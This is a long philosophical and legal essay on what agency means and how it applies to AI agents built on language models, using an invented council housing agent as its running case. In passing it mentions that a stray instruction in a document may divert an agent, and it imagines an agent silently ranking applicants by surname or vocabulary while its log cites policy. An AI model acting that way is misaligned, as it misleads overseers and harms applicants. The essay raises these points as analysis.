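# Agency in philosophy and law, and how to break it into parts for AI systems

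## What "agent" means in philosophy, in law and in computing

In the most general sense, an agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act. Philosophy, law and computing each have their own theory of both. Philosophers want to know what separates the things a person does from the things that merely happen to her. Lawyers use "agent" for someone who acts on another person's behalf and can change that person's legal position, as a company's buyer commits the company when she orders stock. Computer scientists use the word for a system, usually a program, that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them.

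Sharing the word "agent" did little harm while philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists rarely discussed the same thing, but AI agents have changed that. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a move from models that produce content to systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Such a system may book flights, write and run code, or deal with a company's customers. It usually acts for someone, and it can leave them owing money. If a philosopher refuses to call it an agent and an engineer insists that it is one, they may only be using the word differently.

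### Three uses that come apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense in which agency is nearly everywhere, because anything that changes another thing acts on it, as acid acts on metal. Philosophers usually mean something much narrower, the performance of intentional actions. They often begin, as the encyclopedia's entry on action does, with the contrast between what people do and what merely happens to them.

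A sleepwalker who goes downstairs and opens the front door moves in an organised way, but in the philosopher's narrow sense she does not act. Criminal lawyers draw a similar line. Under Australia's federal criminal code, conduct is voluntary only if it is a product of the person's will, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Voluntariness* explains that an act performed during sleep is not. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-201* groups movements during sleep with reflexes, convulsions and conduct under hypnosis. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines "act" more broadly as any bodily movement, voluntary or involuntary, so under that definition the sleepwalker does act, though involuntarily.

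In law, an agent in the sense of a representative is defined by a relation more than by a capacity. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law on agency, the relation arises when one person, the principal, shows that she agrees to another's acting on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty. Someone can act for another's benefit without standing in that relation. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* gives the example of a website whose commercial sponsor had contributed $8,000. A woman sued both the operator and the sponsor over a message on the site that connected her to looted paintings. The judges all agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's conduct, because it had no right to control what the operator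 published.

Legal personhood, the status of a being that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, is a separate concept. A newborn is a legal person and can own a house, but she cannot contract to sell it. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) distinguishes this status from the ability to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties through one's own actions. Fourie calls this ability "legal agency", which is different from the relation between agent and principal that the American Law Institute defines. DeMott points out that a minor with a minimum of physical and mental ability may serve as someone else's agent and bind that person to a transaction to which the minor could not bind herself.

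Unlike a newborn, a corporation has no body, yet it owns property, makes contracts and goes to court in its own name, with people signing for it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the corporation itself acts in their sense of the word. Fourie recounts Peter French's argument that a company's decision procedures turn many people's intentions into a decision of the company's own, and Manuel Velasquez's reply that actions always originate in the members.

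In computing, the threshold for being an agent can be very low. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defined an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that if taking input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. Their narrower definition requires a system to be part of an environment, and to sense it and act on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. Its actions must also affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because it runs once and stops, and its output does not normally change what it will read next. A spell checker that corrects text as someone types might qualify.

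A thermostat also counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, because it senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it will sense next. They accepted this, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". *Agents Situated in Environments*, from an AI textbook, also counts the thermostat as an agent, on the grounds that it has built-in preferences, such as for a pleasant room. According to the textbook, the thermostat arguably does not know that it has these preferences, and an agent's preferences are often those of its designer. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) think that a motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency, but they see little reason to deny some to a robot vacuum cleaner or to a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle. A grain of sand carried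 by the current has no agency, even if it happens to follow the same path as the larva.

Computer scientists need not worry much about whether a thermostat counts as an agent, because the label implies so little in their field. Russell and Norvig offered the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems and said they did not mean it to divide the world into agents and non-agents. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from the field and found that all of them included autonomy, roughly the capacity to act without step-by-step direction from outside. Their own account does not require human-like mental states.

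Franklin and Graesser noted that "agent" can mean one who acts or one who acts in another's place with permission, and argued that anyone who does the second also does the first. That seems right about people, but a program that acts for somebody is not necessarily that person's agent in law. American legislation on electronic commerce uses "electronic agent" for a program that can start or respond to a transaction without human review. As DeMott explains, the common law still treats such a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine, because only a person can be an agent or a principal. A program can therefore meet an engineer's definition of an agent and be called an "electronic agent" in a statute without being anyone's agent at common law.

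### How an AI agent works

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for information and media technology, acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an AI agent is. There is more agreement about how engineers build one.

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Developers have trained current models to follow instructions and lay out the steps a task requires, but a language model on its own only returns text. To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in an ordinary program, often called scaffolding, that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its output.

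*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks to have a two-week trip to Bora Bora planned and booked. The wrapping program assembles a text that contains standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools, such as a flight search and a payment service. The model's output may include a request, in an agreed format, to search for flights on certain dates. The wrapping program runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again on the longer text. This time the output may be a request to book a hotel, or a question for the user. The loop continues until the output marks the job as finished or the program reaches a limit set by its developers.

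A model usually doesn't change from one call to the next. It can use only what it learned in training and the text it receives. An agent's memory therefore consists mostly of what the wrapping program stores and feeds back to the model, which is the record of the current job and perhaps notes from earlier ones.

Tools let an agent buy the tickets, whereas a chatbot without them can only suggest an itinerary. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what it can do with its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to do a task. The two vary independently. An agent that can only read a database may freely choose how to search it, while one that can make payments may have to follow a detailed script. Controls on an agent include limits on access, automatic checks on its planned actions, points at which a person must approve, and a log of what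 happened. Engineers can also set several agents to work together, with one supervising the others and calling on them as if they were tools.

Software that acts without supervision is not new, and Desai and Riedl mention web crawlers and automated trading systems as examples. In their view, one could in principle list everything such an older program might do in response to its inputs, even if the list was too long to test, whereas a language model can produce any sentence, so the possible actions of an agent built on one are correspondingly open-ended. But people still set most of the agent's goals from outside, according to Chai and Railton, and its freedom lies in choosing intermediate goals and plans.

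### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether such a system is "really" an agent may want to know any of four things.

- Is it an agent at all? Does it act, or does it only cause things to happen, as the weather does?
- Is it morally responsible? Would it make sense to blame it, beyond being annoyed with it or switching it off?
- What is its legal status? It might be a person in law, a mere thing, or something in between.
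- For whom does it act? Whose instructions count, and who is bound by the result?

Answering one of these questions seldom settles the others. A newborn has full status as a person but is not responsible for anything. A sleepwalker is a person we normally hold responsible, but she is not acting while she sleepwalks. A thermostat may count as an agent on an engineer's definition, but nobody thinks it deserves blame for a cold room. Fourie makes the general point that an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if the entity does not meet the demanding requirements of moral agency.

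In practice people confuse these questions, sometimes with money at stake. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly indicated to a customer that he could get a discount. The airline refused to pay it, and he went to a tribunal in British Columbia. Desai and Riedl report that the airline argued it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. This defence mixed together claims about whom the chatbot acted for, what its legal status was and who was responsible. The tribunal rejected it. Desai and Riedl hold that software lacks agency, and they worry that saying otherwise will help companies escape liability. But whether the chatbot did anything is a separate question from who should pay, so one can agree that the airline should have paid and still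 think that the chatbot did something.

### A housing office

An invented case helps keep the questions apart. A city council owns a stock of flats and sets the policy for allocating them, which gives fixed weights to overcrowding, medical need and time on the waiting list. The council's housing office runs an AI agent of the kind just described, with the policy in its instructions. The agent can read the applications and the list of empty flats, and it has a tool for signing documents in the council's name. It ranks the applicants, picks a tenant for each flat and signs the lease, subject to an official's veto.

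The official's veto is hard to place among IMDA's four levels of human involvement. At one end, a person reviews and approves every action. At the other, the agent needs no approval and people at most audit its actions afterwards. The official can stop any lease, which seems close to the strict end, but leases don't need her agreement and go through even when she is away.

The philosophical accounts of agency bear first on whether the software is an agent. If agents act for reasons, the question is whether it has anything like beliefs and intentions that lead it to pick one family over another, or only produces text that reads as though it had. The answer also matters for moral responsibility, because we usually blame only those who can understand and weigh reasons. If agency is goal-directed behaviour and comes in degrees, the question is how well we can predict the picks by supposing that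 the software aims at something, and whether that something is the council's policy. If an agent must maintain itself, even excellent predictions would not be enough to show that the software is one. It would have to keep itself in existence by what it does, so that an allocation could go well or badly for it as well as for the tenants.

A lawyer can leave all this open and ask on whose behalf the software signs. Suppose it misreads the policy and leases a flat to a family that does not qualify. Did the council authorise that lease, and must it honour it? The family wrongly turned away will want to know whether the council, the official or the software's supplier is legally responsible, and whether the law could ever sensibly hold the software itself responsible.

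One can also break the case into parts without seeking a verdict. One way is to rate the software on several dimensions, such as how independently it works and how many kinds of task it can handle. Another is to look at the whole office, where the council supplies the goal, the software does the planning and the signing tool carries out the result, and ask whether the agent is one of these parts or the whole arrangement. Whatever philosophers and lawyers conclude, the council still has to decide whether to let the software choose tenants. It also has to consider whether it has already done so, since the official never uses her veto.

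## The view that an agent acts for reasons

The most influential philosophical account of agency is modeled on the intentional actions of adult humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates it above all with Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention* and a 1963 essay by Donald Davidson. Anscombe and Davidson disagreed about a good deal, but both held in these works that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. On this view, an agent is a being that can act for reasons, so whether an AI system is an agent depends on what acting for a reason requires.

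### The question "Why?"

Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies. Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, illustrate this with a man who is sketching. He moves his pencil to draw a robot, and he draws the robot to express his enthusiasm for human-AI interaction. Each answer gives a wider purpose, until we reach the intention with which he acts. The question still applies if the answer is "no particular reason". But if someone replies that she wasn't aware of what she was doing, as a sleepwalker might when asked why she opened the front door, the question does not apply and she did not act intentionally.

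The man knows what he is doing without having to watch his hand. Anscombe calls this practical knowledge. In the summary that Zhang and Varshney use, someone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it and can explain why, in both cases without observing herself.

Anscombe contrasted this with ordinary observation by imagining a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if both include butter and the shopper actually bought margarine, his mistake is in the shopping, while the detective's is in the notes.

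The same event can also be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Suppose you turn on the light and, without knowing it, alert a burglar. You turned on the light intentionally but did not intentionally alert the burglar. Anscombe and Davidson still counted alerting the burglar as something you did, because it was the same event as turning on the light.

### Reasons as causes

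Davidson held that a reason is a pair of states, a belief and a "pro-attitude", his term for any state that favours some kind of action. Pro-attitudes include desires, principles and a sense of duty. For example, a woman goes to the kitchen cupboard because she wants coffee and believes there is some in it. This desire and belief justify what she does, at least in the thin sense that they make going to the cupboard sensible from her point of view.

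Davidson added that the pair of desire and belief must cause the action. Suppose the woman also wants to escape a dull guest, and believes that going to the kitchen would let her do so. She then has two reasons, and both would justify the trip. Davidson held that if she went only for the coffee, that is because the wish for coffee caused her to go and the wish to escape did not. Most philosophers of action have accepted some version of this view.

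A person's desire and belief can cause the movement they favour without making it an intentional action. Davidson himself gave the standard example. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause his hand to open, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the encyclopedia describes it as the most serious problem for the causal theory.

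A common fix is to require that the belief and desire guide the movement while it happens. If a finger had caught on the rope, a climber who meant to drop his companion would have freed it, whereas the nervous climber's hand would not have adjusted to anything. This requirement seems promising, but Davidson doubted that anyone could fully specify the right way for a belief and desire to cause an action.

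### Intentions, and desires about desires

Davidson at first thought that having an intention was no more than having a suitable desire and belief. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions do work of their own. Someone can want to spend August in Lisbon and also want to spend it at home, and there is nothing wrong with her. Once she intends to go to Lisbon, the matter is settled. Her intention persists, so that she doesn't reopen the question every morning without some new reason. It sets her further problems, such as finding a flight, and it filters her options: she will not seriously consider a job that starts in Oslo on the tenth. People have limited time to think, and they could hardly coordinate with each other or with their own future selves if they had to decide everything afresh. (Legal scholars have put this account to use in tort law.)

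Harry Frankfurt asked what separates persons from other agents. His 1971 article describes an unwilling addict who wants the drug but also wants this desire not to move him. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire that he does not identify with. Frankfurt thought that persons have attitudes towards their own desires, and that an agent without such attitudes may act but lacks the kind of will that a person has. David Velleman went further and argued that if someone can disown the states that cause her action, then explaining the action by those states leaves out her own part in it. Alfred Mele replied that the addict does take part in what he does, though in a defective way. Mele's reply seems right, and it seems to answer similar complaints about the causal theory, because the theory can explain action without explaining the best kind of action.

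Some philosophers reject the causal theory altogether. On non-causal views, giving someone's reason means identifying the goal that makes sense of what she did, and having that goal is not a matter of being in a state that causes her to act. Others hold that a person can start an action spontaneously, with no reason or prior intention. Some of them say that the agent herself is the cause, and that her causing the action cannot be reduced to her desires and beliefs causing it. This view is attractive because it answers the worry that the causal theory turns actions into things that merely happen inside people, but it requires an unfamiliar kind of causation. It would also make agency hard to find in software, where engineers can describe every step as one state producing the next, although neuroscientists might hope to describe people in the same way.

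### The case that AI agents have beliefs and desires

Philosophers developed all these conditions by thinking about people, whose agency nobody doubted. Wong (2025) points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* that philosophers have mostly asked which parts of a person's behaviour are actions, and seldom whether a given system can act at all. With an AI system, we have to ask whether it can act before we ask which parts of its behaviour are actions.

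*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) gives the fullest argument that some AI systems meet Davidson's requirement. The paper is about whether things can go well or badly for such systems, but much of its argument concerns belief and desire. It focuses on "language agents", AI agents that keep their observations, goals and plans as text. The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character starts with a written backstory that includes its job, relationships and goals. As the character moves around, the program adds descriptions of what it observes to its memory. A language model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The program adds the plan to the memory too, and the plan shapes what the character does next. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day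 party, visited every resident to invite them and ask what activities they would like, then worked their answers into the plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then go through the leading theories of belief and desire. According to one family of theories, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the party planner has such dispositions. On Daniel Dennett's view, a system has beliefs if treating it as rational predicts its behaviour well, and the party planner meets this condition too. Other philosophers also require certain internal states. For Jerry Fodor, these states must have meanings, cause behaviour, and largely follow the generalisations of common sense, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want. The characters' memories consist of English sentences, which have meanings and affect what the characters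 do, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that English is the characters' language of thought.

Some theories of belief may exclude language agents. If belief involves a disposition to have conscious experiences, as Eric Schwitzgebel thinks, then an AI system without consciousness is at best a borderline believer. If belief requires the detailed organisation of human cognition, language agents may not qualify either. But most theories require neither, so a sceptic who denies that language agents have beliefs has to defend a further condition.

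The sentences might have meaning only for the people who read them, which is a reason to look inside the model. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained a second program to predict, from the model's internal activity alone, whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The second program was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein take this and similar findings as strong evidence that language models represent the world.

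They are much less sure about action. A system with desires must have fairly stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) is similarly cautious. It says language agents set subgoals and plan in several steps, but it claims only that engineers can already build systems with some key properties of a being with wellbeing.

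This view also risks attributing desires to too many things, since a puppet can behave as though it had them. According to Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides on the debate, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deal with this by ruling out any system whose every movement we can explain by someone else's beliefs and desires about that movement. This excludes puppets, because the puppeteer's beliefs and desires explain their movements, and corporations, because their employees' beliefs explain what they do. It doesn't exclude language agents, whose designers have no beliefs about their particular outputs, so the housing office's software would be a better candidate for a mind than the city council.

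### Goals that may not be desires

Patrick Butlin accepts only part of this argument. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he defended calling a system an agent if it learns from rewards, but not if it learns only to match examples. Learning from rewards makes a system sensitive to instrumental value, or how far an output helps to achieve something. In the abstract of a later paper, on PhilPeople, he says it is not obvious that language agents are agents at all, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. According to the Sorbonne slides, he concludes that the Smallville characters are agents, because their memories and stored goals let them learn which outputs serve those goals, but he doubts that they want anything.

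His doubt rests on Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. Radioman doesn't want to hear music or news, and sees nothing good about radios being on. The state combines with his beliefs to produce action, just as a desire would, but it seems to give him no reason to turn on a radio. If so, a stored goal that merely combines with information to produce behaviour might not give an AI agent a reason to act either.

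Butlin therefore adds two requirements. The system must use the goal in practical reasoning, a process that succeeds or fails depending on whether it selects actions that serve the system's aims. The system must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, as people do when frustration leads them to give up a desire. The Smallville characters fail the second requirement, because their designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect on their memories without reconsidering those goals. Whether they meet the first depends on what the underlying model learned in training, because predicting how a story about a party planner continues is not obviously the same as planning a party.

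The point about prediction was stronger in 2023 than it is now, since developers have come to rely more on training that rewards models for completing whole tasks. The point about coherence has weakened less. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond to cases of compulsion by arguing that a compulsive urge bypasses a person's ordinary reasoning, whereas a language agent reasons from its basic goals to the means. But Radioman could also reason about means. He might work out how to get into a locked room with a silent radio in it, and his urge would still look like an urge. So the dispute is about where basic goals come from and how they relate to each other, which an agent's skill at planning cannot settle.

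Some philosophers think the missing element is feeling. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers distinguishes desires that involve feeling from goal states, which he says many philosophers confuse with them. He holds that pleasure and displeasure enter into nearly all decisions. *Desire homuncularism* suggests that language models may combine complex models of the world with goals as thin as a thermostat's, which would make them, in Keith Frankish's phrase, "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". A lack of feeling may well matter for whether an AI agent can be harmed. It matters less for whether the agent acts for reasons in Davidson's sense, because his pro-attitudes include much that has little to do with feeling. For example, a clerk who applies a rule from duty has a reason for what she does even if she doesn't care how the case comes out.

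### Whether written plans guide behaviour

Even if an AI agent's files contain something like beliefs and goals, Davidson would still ask whether they cause what it does, and in the right way. The wrapping program feeds the plan back to the model, so the plan is guaranteed some causal influence, but the model may not respond to what the plan means. Suppose the housing policy's mention of medical need leads the model to favour applicants whose letters contain a lot of clinical vocabulary, whether or not they are ill. As with the climber's loosened grip, the policy has then caused the ranking without guiding it, even if the ranking is correct.

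*Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports experiments in which models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or numbers of lives saved, and reported consistent preferences. The quality of their work did not change when they had an opportunity to achieve an outcome they had said they preferred. It did change when the prompt urged them to make an effort, gave them a role to play or contained signs that the task was harmful. So the preferences that models report seem to do little to motivate them, which weakens the case for inferring a model's desires from its answers to a questionnaire. The results are less damaging to the claim that goals in an agent's instructions guide it, since instructions did affect the models' work. The experiments did not test plans that an agent writes for itself.

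An AI system may not meet Bratman's conditions even if its plan stays in a file until something deletes it and a program filters its options, for example by blocking a second lease on the same flat. The model reads the file anew at every call, and nothing ensures that it will treat the matter as settled. A stray instruction in a document may divert it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that we should not presume that such systems sustain coherent goals as normal agents do, because even with memory and tools they inherit language models' unpredictability, false statements and openness to manipulation. People also drop plans for silly reasons, so some lapses are compatible with having intentions. But if small changes of wording regularly overturned the plan, it would be hard to see what the software had settled.

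*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* proposes a stricter test for intentions than finding the word "plan" in a file. Researchers would take an internal state of the model, test which functions it performs, and count it as an intention only if it does what intentions do and doesn't match the profile of a belief or a desire.

Anscombe's question "Why?" exposes a different weakness. An AI agent can answer it fluently, but if someone asks after the job is over, the model composes an explanation from the record, as the detective does. A plan that it wrote beforehand and then followed is more like the shopping list. There is a little evidence that models have something closer to direct self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that, in certain scenarios, models could notice and name known concepts whose representations had been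 inserted into their internal activity. This is much less than knowing why they took an action such as signing a lease.

Zhang and Varshney think that no improvement of this kind would help. They argue that people learn to give reasons among other conscious beings who can understand and challenge them, and that an AI system's explanations, however convincing, only simulate this. The objection holds only if AI systems lack consciousness and giving reasons requires it. Neither claim follows from the three conditions on practical knowledge, so someone who accepts Anscombe's account could reject the conclusion.

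Frankfurt's condition is the one the Smallville characters are furthest from meeting. A model can easily write that it endorses its instructions, but that statement would have to affect which goals the system acts on, and nothing in the Smallville design makes it do so. Frankfurt would conclude only that the characters are not persons, which leaves open whether they are agents.

### What moral agency adds

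A being can act for reasons without being open to blame. A dog that scratches at the door to get out is a plausible example. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Semler (2025) imagines that Tommy destroys Marvin's house. How we should judge this depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Semler also distinguishes being able to do wrong from being responsible for the wrong one does, though people tend to confuse the two.

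Semler argues that consciousness is not necessary for moral agency, so an AI system could have it in principle. Semler holds that existing systems are not moral agents because they lack mental states, and so cannot act intentionally, and because they have only a minimal level of the moral competence required, which includes responding to moral reasons and understanding them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach the opposite conclusion about mental states, although both sides appeal to theories based on interpretation and theories based on inner representation. They may disagree partly because they look at different systems. Semler assesses language models and systems that learn from rewards, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base much of their argument on the text files around the model.

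In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa recounts a case for artificial moral agency that does not rely on mental states. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that we describe agents abstractly enough for people and machines to share the same features. On their account, an agent interacts with its surroundings, operates without outside influence and adapts to experience. Deborah Johnson objected that this leaves out the people who design artificial systems and the social setting in which they work. She would call such systems moral entities, but not moral agents.

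Popa takes the middle position that AI systems can have a kind of agency but are not morally responsible, because they pursue goals that people set. For example, an app that monitors mental health may overestimate a user's risk of self-harm because its designers chose to err on the side of caution. When the app goes wrong, we should hold the designers responsible, and perhaps also the doctor who recommended it.

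The origin of the goals may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. The housing official also gets her policy from the council, and nobody would excuse her from all responsibility for that reason. We hold her responsible partly because she can see when the policy produces a cruel result and can object. This is much closer to Semler's requirement of responding to moral reasons. An AI agent might also object if its developers had trained it to. To find out whether it was responding to the cruelty, we would want to know whether it objected in cases unlike those in its training, and whether it gave way as soon as someone reworded the instruction.

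Even an AI system that passed might not take the official's place. Semler thinks a moral agent without consciousness could not fill certain roles in a moral community. Guilt seems relevant here, because we often want someone who has wronged us to feel bad about it, and a system that felt nothing could at most behave as though it did.

### The applicant who came second

Suppose a father who shares one room with his two children applies for a flat. The housing agent ranks him second, behind a woman who has more points because of her medical need, and signs a lease with her. Its log contains the sentence "Another household had higher priority." Did it reject him for a reason?

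Strictly, it set out to let the flat to her. If it did that intentionally, then turning him down was also its action, just as alerting the burglar was yours. The council's policy is certainly a reason why he lost. But a spreadsheet with the same weights would also have put him second, and we would not say the spreadsheet had a reason of its own.

We can at least test whether the policy guided the choice by changing the files and running the case again. If it did, removing the medical evidence from the woman's file should put the father first, and changing his surname or the style of his letter should have no effect. If his surname moves him down the list, the policy in the log would justify the decision without explaining it, like the reason given by the woman who says she went to the kitchen for coffee when she was really escaping her guest. The father has good reason to care about this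 whether or not software can have beliefs.

If the ranking does follow the policy, the agent still has to do more than the spreadsheet. It might notice that a doctor's letter is missing and ask for it, or check the claim another way if the doctor doesn't reply. If it reliably adapts in this way, there is a fair case that it rejected him for a reason in Davidson's sense, with the policy as the pro-attitude. Someone who finds the Radioman example convincing will say that the software has no more reason to put the sick first than Radioman has to turn on radios. Neither side should conclude that the father can blame the agent, because nothing so far shows that it understands why illness or overcrowding matters.

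If the applicant asks the official why she turned him down, she can explain the policy, but she would have to read the log to learn anything about his case. By Anscombe's test, she did not turn him down intentionally.

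## The view that agency is goal-directed behaviour and comes in degrees

Whether the housing agent rejected the father for a reason depends on what we require of its inner states. Many people who try to measure agency prefer to start with behaviour. On their view, an agent is a system whose behaviour we can explain and predict by supposing that it aims at some outcome. A system is goal-directed to the extent that we can do this, and it can be quite goal-directed without feeling anything or resembling a human being inside.

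One argument for this view is that we already judge each other's goals by behaviour. We can tell that a neighbour is trying to catch a bus without examining his brain, because he runs towards the stop and slows down if the bus pulls away. We say similar things about dogs and, with less confidence, about fish. If having a goal required a particular kind of inner state, all these judgments would be provisional until philosophers agreed on the state and neuroscientists found it. The view also fits the intuition that some things have more agency than others. In the third post of the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. Finally, anyone who worries about what an AI system will do needs to know what goals it is pursuing, whether or not it has experiences.

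### Predicting a system by its goals

Daniel Dennett gave the view its best-known form. He held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by assuming it has beliefs and desires really has them. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. To predict a falling stone, we apply the laws of physics. To predict an alarm clock, we can ignore the physics and assume that it will work as its makers intended. Neither method gets us far with a chess program, because hardly anyone could trace its code fast enough. But we can assume that it wants to win and knows the position, work out a good move and expect it to play that.

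Dennett thought beliefs are objective patterns and do not exist only in the eye of whoever makes the prediction. *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief, and Dennett wanted something from both. On one, whether a person has a belief is an internal fact that others can discover, like whether she has a virus. On the other, it is more like whether she has style or talent. Dennett imagined a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle, and an Earthling who overhears a husband on the phone telling his wife that he is bringing his boss home to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian needs an enormous calculation to reach the same prediction, and cannot see how the Earthling managed without one, so someone who knew only the physics would miss the pattern. In a passage reproduced in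 Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett describes such patterns as imposing themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor". The husband, for example, would have taken another road if one had been closed.

Unfortunately, the intentional stance also works on thermostats. We can say that the thermostat wanted the room at 65 degrees, noticed that it was colder and thought that closing the switch would help. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests ruling this out by requiring that explanations in terms of wants unify behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation fits all of them and nothing else. For a simple thermostat, one mechanical explanation is enough. The housing agent might look for proof of an illness by writing to a doctor, searching an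 old file or asking the applicant, and it would be hard to say what these actions have in common without mentioning their purpose.

### Agents at a chosen level of description

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defined agency without referring to beliefs and desires, using the three conditions mentioned earlier in connection with moral agency. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous, in their sense, if it can change its own state without directly responding to the environment. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, as when it learns from experience.

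Whether a system meets these conditions depends on which of its features we choose to observe. Floridi and Sanders called this choice the level of abstraction. One of their examples was a machine that Donald Michie made out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads that stood for moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose a move, and after each game added or removed beads according to the result. Someone who watches a long series of games sees the machine improve, and so regards it as an agent. It doesn't seem to be an agent to someone who watches only one game and sees no learning, or to someone who reads the whole procedure and sees a fixed rule for handling beads.

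It seems odd that learning more about a system could take away its agency. But the alternative is to say that one level is the true one, and it is hard to see which. The housing agent raises the same difficulty, because it does not adapt during a single call to the language model but does adapt over a month in which it keeps notes on which doctors reply and changes how it chases evidence.

Christian List and Philip Pettit took a similar approach to groups in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. For them, an agent has representations of how things are, motivations that specify how things should be, and a capacity to act when the two don't match. Their simplest example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. A firm can also meet these conditions by keeping accounts, setting targets and changing its prices when sales fall short. So can a court, which establishes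 facts, aims to apply the law and issues orders.

List and Pettit used puzzles about voting to answer the obvious objection that only the members of a group really do anything. Suppose three judges must award damages if there was a valid contract, the defendant broke it and the claimant lost money as a result. Each judge doubts a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so each would dismiss the claim if deciding alone. But if the court votes point by point, each point passes by two votes to one, and the court has to award damages. The court then holds a position that none of its members holds. Someone predicting its later rulings would do better to rely on the court's findings, because the judges' private verdicts would be misleading.

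List and Pettit thought only that we sometimes explain what happens better by treating a group as an agent. They did not think that a group is something over and above its members and how they are organised. If they are right, the city council could be an agent, and so could the software it uses to rent out its flats.

### Whether a system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that links what a system observes to what it does. On this definition, good results are not enough for agency. The paper gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water perfectly, but it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would probably change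 the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

Their main illustration is a mouse in the middle one of three squares, which can step left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it meant to with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Stepping right therefore gets it the cheese 70% of the time, and stepping left 30%. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the odds reverse, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start stepping left once it has had time to learn this. If the mouse does switch, the experimenter can infer that its step is a decision. To find out what the decision is for, she can break the link between where the mouse lands and whether it gets the cheese. If further changes to the ice then make no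 difference to what the mouse does, landing on the right was only a means of getting the cheese.

The same test applies to a thermostat. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

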